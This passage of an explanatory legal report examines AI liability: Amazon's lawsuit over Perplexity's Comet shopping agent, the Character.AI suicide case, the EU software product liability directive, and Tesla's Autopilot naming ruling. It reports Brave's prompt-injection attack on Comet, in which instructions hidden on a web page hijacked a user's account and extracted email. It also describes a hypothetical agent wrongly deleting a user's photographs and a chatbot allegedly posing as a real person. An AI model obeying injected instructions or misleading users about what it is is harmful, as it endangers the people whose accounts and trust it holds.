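ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports Workday's position that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. The website that Lin quoted had a different emphasis, but a company will naturally describe its software more modestly when defending a lawsuit than when selling it, and Workday was already calling itself a software provider in 2023. The new emphasis is not evidence that recruiters review applications any differently.

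The legal-agent theory gives vendors a reason to have a person approve each rejection. That approval would improve oversight only if the person had the time and confidence to disagree, which the recruiting director in *From Tool to Agent* found difficult. There were 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, but these figures don't include when or why the employers made that choice, so they can't be used to tell whether the lawsuit changed anyone's practice.

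The ruling on bias-testing data could have mixed effects. A vendor that expects to be sued has good reason to test its software, but also to run the tests through its lawyers so that the results stay confidential. It might then find and fix more problems, but applicants and employers would have a harder time checking whether it had.

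## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a shopping assistant is a tool or an actor

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Perplexity replied that its users were the ones visiting Amazon, an argument similar to Workday's claim that its customers decide whom to reject. In August 2026 a federal appeals court accepted Perplexity's argument for the time being and called the agent "a tool, not a person". Perplexity had told the public nine months earlier that this kind of software was becoming more than a tool.

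### How the assistant shops

Comet is a browser that people install on their own computers. Perplexity built it on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, and it mostly works like any other browser. Its AI agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, is optional, and users click a tab to turn it on.

Suppose a user logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a pack of batteries. Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model works out the next step. The servers send back an instruction, such as searching for "AA batteries" or clicking on a product, and the Assistant carries it out in the browser. Amazon then sends the next page to the user's computer, and the process repeats. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), which describes the company's appeal brief, the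 Assistant cannot log in to an Amazon account by itself and needs the user's authorisation for purchases.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, as Amazon's expert accepted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sided with Perplexity, explained to the appeals court in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that the user's password stays on the user's device, as does the cookie, a short piece of data Amazon uses to recognise a logged-in customer. Every request that reaches Amazon therefore comes from a customer's computer with that customer's credentials.

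### Why Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself

A browser identifies itself to each website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet sends the same string as Chrome, so Amazon could not use it to distinguish the Assistant from a person shopping in Chrome. Amazon complained to Perplexity in August 2025 and tried to block the Assistant. In its lawsuit, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon said that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer".

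Amazon's stated concern was its customers' safety. An AI agent that reads web pages is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text or an image and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack on Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, instructions hidden on the page let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from Gmail. A seller could similarly hide instructions in an Amazon product photo.

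Perplexity said Amazon's real motive was to protect its advertising, which earned $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. An agent looking for batteries can ignore sponsored products and suggestions to add something to the basket for free delivery. Security and advertising are both plausible motives, and Amazon could act on either if it could recognise the Assistant. It could look out for hijacked sessions, but it could also shut out an agent that ignores its adverts.

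Copying Chrome's user-agent string is weak evidence of deceit, because websites often treat unfamiliar browsers badly and several other browsers send nearly the same string. Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant after Amazon had asked is stronger evidence that the company wanted to avoid being blocked. Amazon's own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", buys from other retailers' websites. According to Perplexity, it often does so without the retailers' knowledge.

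### An employee in November, a browser in April

Perplexity responded to Amazon with a blog post called "Bullying is Not Innovation". It wrote that software had been a tool like a wrench for 50 years, but was now "also becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent" (quoted in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*). It accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Perplexity also wanted AI assistants to be indistinguishable from their users, according to AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*.

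In its appeal brief of 1 April 2026, Perplexity compared Comet to Safari, Apple's web browser. It argued that Perplexity does not visit Amazon when someone uses Comet to go there, just as Apple does not when someone uses Safari. It likened the screenshots to what a person would see by looking over the user's shoulder.

In both descriptions the Assistant works for the user, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But they have different implications under a law about who enters a computer system. A human assistant who logs in to somebody else's Amazon account enters the system herself and could be sued. If a company supplied that assistant and told her where to click, Amazon would have an obvious argument for suing the company as well. Comparing the Assistant to a browser avoids both problems.

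Amazon told the court that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Yet Amazon's own complaint refers to "agentic AI tools like Comet". Both companies had called the software a tool before the judges did, but they disagreed about who was using it.

### The March injunction

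Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking that allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and thereby obtained information from a protected computer. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon made a second claim under a similar California law.

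On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was accessing password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a case about a company that let people manage several social media accounts in one place. The Ninth Circuit held there that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have agreed to it, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon had sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop, and Chesney treated the letter as sufficient to revoke Perplexity's access.

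At the hearing, Chesney said that people ought to be allowed to bring in shopping assistants, but that she was "kind of stuck" with a very broad statute. Her order defined an AI agent as any software deployed through Comet that could "autonomously or semi-autonomously perform actions" on other companies' websites for a user. This definition depended on what the software did, so Perplexity could not have avoided the order by renaming the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order later that month while it considered the appeal.

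### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On 4 August a three-judge panel vacated the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The panel read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. It concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

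That left the user and Perplexity as the parties who might have accessed Amazon. The panel turned to *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The user's browser had entered Amazon's system. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, which the panel held did not by itself count as entry.

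Amazon had argued that the instructions made Perplexity responsible. It compared a company that steers an agent through a user's computer to an arsonist who says, "I didn't send that mail bomb, the postman did" (quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*). Perplexity answered that its users were not deliverymen, since they activated and directed the Assistant. This is a fair reply, because the user asked for the batteries, while a postman doesn't know what is in the parcel.

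According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the panel distinguished *Power Ventures* on two grounds. First, the judges in that case had focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. Second, Power Ventures had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site. The closer comparison was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court found no access by the maker of a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does far more than collect data, but Perplexity's servers, like BrandTotal's, did not communicate directly with the website.

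The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule matters even in a private lawsuit because the same words would apply in a prosecution. The judges worried that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for using an AI-assisted browser.

The California claim failed for the same reason. California's law defines access more broadly, but the panel held that it still applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access. The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best product or price for a customer.

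The panel wrote in its opinion, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Because it found no access, it did not decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation. It also did not finally decide the case, but predicted, on the evidence so far, that Amazon was unlikely to win.

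On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the ruling in place. Amazon's claims continue in the district court.

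### If Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon

Even if the Assistant were still called a tool, a different design could have changed the outcome. Suppose Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, which logged in to customers' accounts and requested pages from Amazon. The Assistant would still not be a person, but Perplexity is a company, so it counts as "whoever", and its computers would now be entering Amazon's. Amazon would have a much better argument that Perplexity was accessing its system. The court would then have to decide whether the customers' permission was enough, and *Power Ventures* would favour Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reaches the same conclusion about direct communication between the servers.

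Perplexity once had a product closer to this, "Buy with Pro", which let subscribers buy from Amazon through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon contacted the company about it in November 2024. Because Perplexity managed the accounts, it would be hard to argue that only the subscriber was accessing Amazon.

If the judges had adopted Perplexity's November description and called the Assistant an employee, it would still not have been a legal person, so they would still have had to choose between the user and Perplexity. With the design unchanged, the same computer would have contacted Amazon, and the judges would probably have reached the same answer.

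Calling the Assistant a tool did have a smaller effect. Amazon wanted the court to attribute the Assistant's actions to Perplexity, much as the law attributes an employee's actions to an employer. If the Assistant cannot access anything in its own right, Amazon has to show that Perplexity used it to gain access. But, as with Amazon's coding agent Kiro, calling the Assistant a tool does not determine who counts as its user.

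Daniel Posner, one of Perplexity's lawyers, said on the Law, disrupted podcast episode *Perplexity Wins Landmark Victory Against Amazon* that the court had ruled on the technical architecture but had also taken "somewhat of a more metaphysical" view of what AI is. He thinks the holding that the software is a tool could be broad, because almost any case about an AI agent will involve a tool. That is also a reason to doubt how much the holding will decide, since courts will need some other fact to tell the cases apart if the software is a tool in all of them.

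The technical design is also an imperfect guide to who is acting. Amazon's lawyer told the judges that if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, the shopping would stop, so the user could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork points out that the shopping would stop only because Perplexity runs the model on its own servers. A less powerful model could do the same job on the user's computer without the connection, and Amazon would probably object just as much. Conversely, a company could send its own requests through customers' computers without their instruction. Amazon would see what looked like ordinary customer traffic, but most engineers would say the company was visiting the site.

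The ruling makes most sense if it depends on both the fact that the user's computer contacted Amazon and the fact that the user had asked for the task. If an agent had a standing instruction to keep a household supplied and chose when and where to shop, only the first fact would clearly hold. Renita Sharma, another of Perplexity's lawyers, said on the same podcast that an agent jointly operated by the company and the user would fall outside the case. Perplexity's servers already determine the Assistant's next click, so the Assistant may be closer to joint operation than she suggests.

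### Who can identify, block or monitor the agent

The ruling does not stop Amazon from trying to detect and block AI agents, and Ropes & Gray recommends technical measures such as bot detection and limits on how fast visitors can make requests. But Amazon has lost, at least for now, the ability to threaten the maker of an agent that works like Comet with a federal hacking claim. Publishers who sided with Amazon wanted to keep that power so they could decide whether to admit agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity's position, welcomed the ruling as a protection for journalists and researchers who study online platforms.

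The court did not order Perplexity to identify the Assistant, and Perplexity says it has no legal duty to do so. This leaves Amazon with the problem a firm would have if Heath Ledger, the invoice agent, used its manager's login. If a customer's account suddenly orders five tablets to a new address, the order might come from the customer, from the Assistant misreading a request, or from someone who has hijacked the Assistant. A label on the agent's traffic would help Amazon investigate. Requiring one would be easier to justify if Amazon could not also use it to exclude competitors, but the CFAA offers no way to impose that condition.

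Perplexity is better placed to monitor the agent because it receives the screenshots and sends the instructions. It says it uses the screenshots only to complete tasks and find software errors, and deletes them within 30 days. The ruling could discourage closer supervision, because the panel left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a website. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a company to limit its control over the agent. That would be bad for safety, and a court could avoid it by distinguishing between steering an agent and stopping it from doing harm. The possibility of tort claims, however, gives developers a reason to supervise more closely, since a customer who lost money to a hijacked agent might sue the developer for failing to take precautions.

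Users have become more exposed to contract claims because the court has named them as the people accessing Amazon. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity is not a party to those terms. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, the provisions on agents apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". A shopper who lets the Assistant browse Amazon without identifying itself may therefore be breaking her contract with Amazon.

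Contract claims can be effective. In 2022 the data company hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn. Later that year, however, a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. But hiQ was a party to that agreement, whereas Amazon would have to bring such a claim against its own customers. It has little commercial reason to do that, and suspending their accounts would be simpler.

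Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, raised the question of whether users could face a hacking claim. The answer is less clear, but the risk seems low for an ordinary shopper. She is allowed to use her own account, and under *Van Buren* a person does not break the law merely by using permitted access for an improper purpose. The Ninth Circuit's concern about criminal liability for users also suggests that it would be reluctant to apply the statute to them. But it did not decide the question of authorisation, so it has not ruled out such a claim.

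Goldman also mentions a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands the facts, ticket brokers used RMG's software to buy up scarce tickets. Ticketmaster succeeded on several legal theories even though RMG's customers apparently operated the software. Amazon might likewise find another claim against Perplexity, and calling the Assistant the user's tool would then not be a complete defence.

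For now, the user's approval of each purchase is the most direct check on the Assistant. It lets her catch the wrong item or a surprising price. It is much less likely to show her that the Assistant skipped a cheaper pack of batteries or followed an instruction hidden in a product photo, because she may never have looked at those pages.

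## Character.AI and the European Union: chatbots and software as products

When software harms the person using it, the dispute is often about whether the software is a product. The answer affects what the injured person must prove, whom she can sue and how the company can defend itself. American courts have had to decide this using rules made for physical goods. The European Union has included software in its definition of a product, under new rules that apply from 9 December 2026.

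### Product, service or speech

A person harmed by a chatbot in the United States can usually claim that its design was defective if the chatbot counts as a product. She has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the chatbot counts as a service, she normally has to prove negligence. If its output counts as speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, her claim may fail even if the company was careless.

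Companies therefore have good reason to avoid the word "product" in court. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, argued that its app's output was protected speech or alternatively that the app was a service, according to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company also argued that strict product liability did not apply to software because software is not a tangible good.

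### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son began using Character.AI, an app where people talk with AI-generated characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide at 14. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that her son's mental health declined severely soon after he started using the app. She also alleged that the app gave users disturbingly realistic experiences and "misrepresents itself as a real person", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

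On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the lawsuit go ahead. Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as characters' remarks about suicide, and others were about the app's design. Conway reasoned that the conversations may have caused the harm, but they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She therefore treated Character.AI as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app".

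Conway did not accept the free speech defence either. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", Futurism reported. But she also found that users have a right to receive that output, and that the company could rely on that right in its defence. The defendants' lawyers had warned that denying chatbots First Amendment protection could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

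Conway allowed the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims to proceed but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Alphabet, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Google remained a defendant because it allegedly helped develop Character.AI. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says that the ruling "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the co-founders in the case. That is an overstatement, because remaining defendants at this stage does not make them liable. As in the early Workday rulings, the judge was testing only the allegations, and she did not find that the app was defective or had caused the death.

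### Separating a chatbot's design from its words

Some features of a chatbot app, such as age checks, are clearly part of its design. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Garcia (2025) criticised a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A company could remove or restrict such a feature without deciding which ideas a character may express.

The chatbot's replies are harder to classify because a company's choices in training and instructing a model influence what it tends to say. If a chatbot stays in character when a child mentions self-harm, the family's lawyer can call this a missing safeguard, and the company's lawyer can call it an objectionable reply. Both descriptions are accurate, but under Conway's approach the first supports a product claim and the second may not. The ruling gives companies a reason to improve safeguards they can test, but leaves unclear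 how far they are liable for what the chatbot says.

It also treats the way a system presents itself as a possible cause of harm. Garcia alleged that the app was at fault partly because it was falsely presented as a person. The person misled here is the user, who may be a child, rather than a manager who checks ALEX-3's work less carefully.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says that Conway applied the same reasoning as courts in litigation over social media addiction, where the platforms had also argued that they were services and not products. According to the guide, courts are moving towards examining software's functions and design instead of excluding it from product law. This approach makes sense, because being intangible does not make a dangerous feature safer. But Conway's order does not bind other courts, and an appeals court could draw the line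 between design and speech elsewhere.

### What the European directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Its definition of a product includes software, alongside electricity and raw materials. According to the recitals, or explanatory notes, in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this covers AI systems whether people install them or use them over the internet. A chatbot company in the EU therefore can't avoid these rules by arguing that it sells access to software rather than a physical object. It might still argue that the rules don't cover the content of a reply, because the recitals say that information, such as the text of an e-book, is not a product.

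The directive lets people claim for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data they do not use for work. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. Nobody can claim under the directive for financial loss or discrimination alone, although other laws may allow it. The directive would therefore not have helped Jake Moffatt recover the difference in his air fare, Derek Mobley challenge his job rejections, or a firm recover money Heath Ledger had sent to the wrong supplier.

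This is a serious limitation for AI agents because many handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's October 2026 warning that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The directive would not make the agent's maker liable for those losses.

A company counts as an AI agent's manufacturer if it develops the agent or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name or trademark on it. If a bank sells a vendor's agent as the bank's own assistant, an injured customer can claim against the bank as if the bank had built it. If the bank sells the same agent under the vendor's name, it would normally be only a distributor, liable only if it failed to identify a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of being asked.

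Injured people can also claim against the maker of a defective component, which could include the AI model inside an agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can claim against the importer as well. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for defects in it.

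### Defects and updates

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it can learn after its release. If a vendor advertises an agent as a digital worker that people can safely leave alone with their files, a court could take that into account when deciding how safe the agent should have been. The vendor can't make an unsafe agent safe just by listing everything that might go wrong.

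The recitals say that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This has a similar effect to California's ban on arguing that AI acted autonomously. But the injured person still has to show that the product was defective, because unexpected behaviour is not always unsafe.

Under the 1985 rules, manufacturers could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product into circulation. That defence suits a kettle damaged after sale better than an agent that its maker changes every month. The new directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

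The directive does not require companies to provide updates, but they can be liable if a product becomes unsafe because they failed to provide one. A user who carelessly ignores an available update may receive less compensation. The rules create an awkward incentive for companies to give up the ability to update their software, since doing so could limit their responsibility for later defects. But most sellers of AI agents have strong commercial reasons to keep that ability.

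### An agent that deletes family photographs

Suppose a woman in Hamburg subscribes in January 2027 to a newly launched AI agent that tidies the files on her laptop. In March the vendor updates the agent, which then wrongly classifies 4,000 family photographs as duplicates and deletes them. She has no backup, and a data recovery firm charges her €900 to restore most of them.

In a negligence claim, her main difficulty would be showing what the vendor did wrong. If it had tested the update thoroughly and still missed the fault, she might lose. The directive makes the vendor's care irrelevant and gives her some help proving the rest of her case.

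| | Negligence | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | She must prove that the vendor failed to take reasonable care | She does not have to prove it |
| Defect | A faulty update may be evidence of carelessness | She must prove that the agent was unsafe, unless the court presumes it |
| Cause | She must link the vendor's carelessness to the deletion | She must link the defect to the deletion, unless the court presumes it |
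| Loss | She must prove a loss that national law compensates | She must prove that she lost private files and what the loss cost her |

She would start with the facts she has, such as the date of the update, the list of missing files and the agent's log of its actions. If these made her claim plausible, she could ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and reports of the same fault from other customers. The court could require the vendor to present it in a form she could understand, while protecting trade secrets. If the vendor failed to disclose the evidence, the court would presume that the agent was defective.

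The court would also presume a defect if she showed that the deletion was an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. Deleting thousands of unique photographs as duplicates seems to qualify. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court can presume what she cannot prove once she shows that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI model works. The vendor can challenge any of these presumptions, for example by producing logs that show another program deleted the files.

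The vendor could not rely on a contract term excluding its liability, or argue that the agent had worked properly until the March update. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the fault, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. That would be hard to argue here, because testing the agent on folders of similar photographs might have revealed the problem.

Its best argument might be that she clicked "approve" when the agent asked to delete 4,000 duplicates. The directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. But the recitals treat some lapses of concentration as foreseeable use that a manufacturer should allow for. A prompt that said only "Remove duplicates?" would give her little chance to notice the mistake. Allowing for such lapses is better than treating every approval as user error, as Amazon seemed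 to do with Kiro.

If an attacker had caused the deletion by hiding an instruction in one of her files, the vendor would still be fully liable to her, as long as its vulnerability to the attack made the agent defective.

She would recover much less if she could have restored the photographs from a backup for free. If she had also used them in her work as a photographer, the directive would give her nothing for them, even if she had kept them mostly for her family. The directive is more generous with physical property, covering a laptop used for both work and private life. Compensation for the sentimental value of any photographs she never got back would depend on national law.

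The new rules cover products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. If the vendor had launched the same agent in 2025, the older rules would normally apply, unless an update had changed it so substantially that the law treated it as a new product. The courts will probably have to decide when an agent that changes every few weeks has become a new product.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

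EU members have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished and that twelve other countries had prepared drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany, one of the twelve, has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026), so at least four countries have now finished.

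Austria will probably miss the deadline. Its government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A consumer generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes its law, someone with the same deleted photographs might have a weaker claim in Vienna than in Hamburg.

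The national laws may also differ, even though the directive is meant to stop countries setting stricter or looser rules except where it allows them to. In a similar survey, the lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) point out that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on excessive difficulties. That could make it easier for claimants to get a presumption in their favour. The lawyers worry that claimants will sue wherever the rules favour them most, and expect that courts may have to decide whether these differences are legal.

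The German industry federation BDI criticised the extension of product liability to software in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), though it welcomed the German government's decision not to add stricter national rules. Small developers could find the cost hardest to bear. Januschewsky, who is about to test an app built for other people, thinks the directive matters more than the EU's AI Act for small firms making their own software. The directive gives such firms some protection. A manufacturer that uses a small firm's software as a component can agree not to reclaim from the firm any compensation the manufacturer pays out, but an injured person can still sue the firm.

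### More pressure on makers than on deployers

Treating AI agents as products should encourage their makers to test each update, keep records and watch for faults after release. A maker might release an update to a small group first, or keep deleted files for 30 days so that users can recover them. The directive does not require these precautions, but it makes the harm from skipping them more expensive for companies. Its effect will depend partly on how many people sue over losses as small as €900. The directive drops the old €500 threshold for property damage, which would have discouraged many smaller claims.

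The EU's Cyber Resilience Act directly imposes a monitoring duty on manufacturers of digital products. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a security flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The duty applies before anyone sues, but an agent that deletes files because of an ordinary programming error would not necessarily trigger it.

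The directive gives much less guidance on how a business should supervise an agent it has bought. Suppose a photo-printing shop uses a vendor's agent to manage customers' online albums. The shop lets the agent delete anything, assigns nobody to watch it and ignores complaints for a week. Customers can claim from the agent's maker if the agent is defective, but if it is safe and the shop gave it a careless instruction, they need a claim against the shop in contract or negligence. The shop would become a manufacturer only in particular circumstances, such as if it built the agent, substantially modified it or put its own brand on it.

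When a defective agent and a careless shop both contribute to a customer's loss, the maker can't reduce what it owes the customer by blaming the shop. This spares customers from having to work out how the two companies should split the compensation. But unless the maker can recover some of the money from the shop under national law, the shop has less reason to supervise the agent properly.

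## Laws and rulings on what an AI system may be called

Product liability rules like the EU's apply to software whatever it is called. In a few cases, governments have regulated the name itself. California's motor vehicle department made Tesla stop advertising its driver-assistance software as "Autopilot", and Oregon and California have restricted the use of health-care titles for AI. These rules reflect a worry that people will watch or question a system less if its name overstates what it can do. The best evidence on this comes from cars, because researchers can film what drivers do with their hands and feet.

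### What drivers thought "Autopilot" meant

Autopilot could steer a car and control its speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere by itself).

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone. *What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) explains that interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 product names, chosen at random, so about 800 people answered questions about each name. The interviewers didn't mention the carmakers or describe what the systems did.

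In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". For each of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist), 33% or fewer thought so. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering function as a "hands-on feature".

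Since the interviewers chose the names at random, the names almost certainly caused the differences. But many people had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so their answers may reflect its reputation as well as the word. The survey also recorded people's beliefs rather than their driving, and few of them had driven a car with a Level 2 system.

A name can also make people underestimate a system. Cadillac built Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain highways, but many respondents thought it unsafe to let go of the wheel.

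### What drivers did

The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment in which 90 people drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a highway. Half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received training that emphasised what it could do. The other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received training that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with their hands behind their head, while the DriveAssist booklet showed a driver whose hands rested near the wheel. Both versions of the training were accurate and included all the important safety information.

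All but two of the 90 drivers understood that they had to pay attention to the road. Yet in all eight collision scenarios the researchers described, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the others that the car would avoid a crash by itself, though it was unlikely to do so in most of the scenarios. On the road, the AutonoDrive drivers kept their hands away from the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the others, and their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54%.

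The two groups behaved differently, but letting go of the wheel was not misuse, because Super Cruise allows it. A better test of supervision came when the system handed back control without advance notice. The branding had no statistically significant effect on whether drivers took the wheel within four seconds. The AAA Foundation's online summary still lists very slow reactions among its key findings, because 23% of AutonoDrive drivers took more than five seconds, against 6% of DriveAssist drivers. A car at 60 mph covers about 130 metres in five seconds, so the difference would matter if real. But the percentages represent perhaps eight people against two, and the researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel.

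The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the pictures, the emphasis and the narrator's tone changed with it. The office experiment had a similar limitation, since ALEX-3 had a reporting line and six months on the team as well as a title.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, changed drivers' expectations through training without changing the system's name. They tested 96 people in a car whose steering system they could make more or less capable. On public roads, drivers whose training had raised their expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, however capable the system was. The training did not affect how fast drivers reacted to an emergency.

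Together, the two studies suggest that a flattering description makes drivers physically less ready to take over. They don't establish that it makes drivers slower to take over, but neither study was large enough to rule out a modest effect on reaction times.

### The California ruling on Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over advertising that began in May 2021. It objected to the product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which Tesla's cars could not do.

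After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found Tesla's marketing misleading. She wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention", the Daily Dot reported. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), she wrote that Tesla's choice of names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

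The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV accepted her findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before a sales suspension would begin.

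Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licence (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding (Carscoops, *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway*, 2026). It told a Los Angeles court that the order "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). The lawsuit appears to be undecided.

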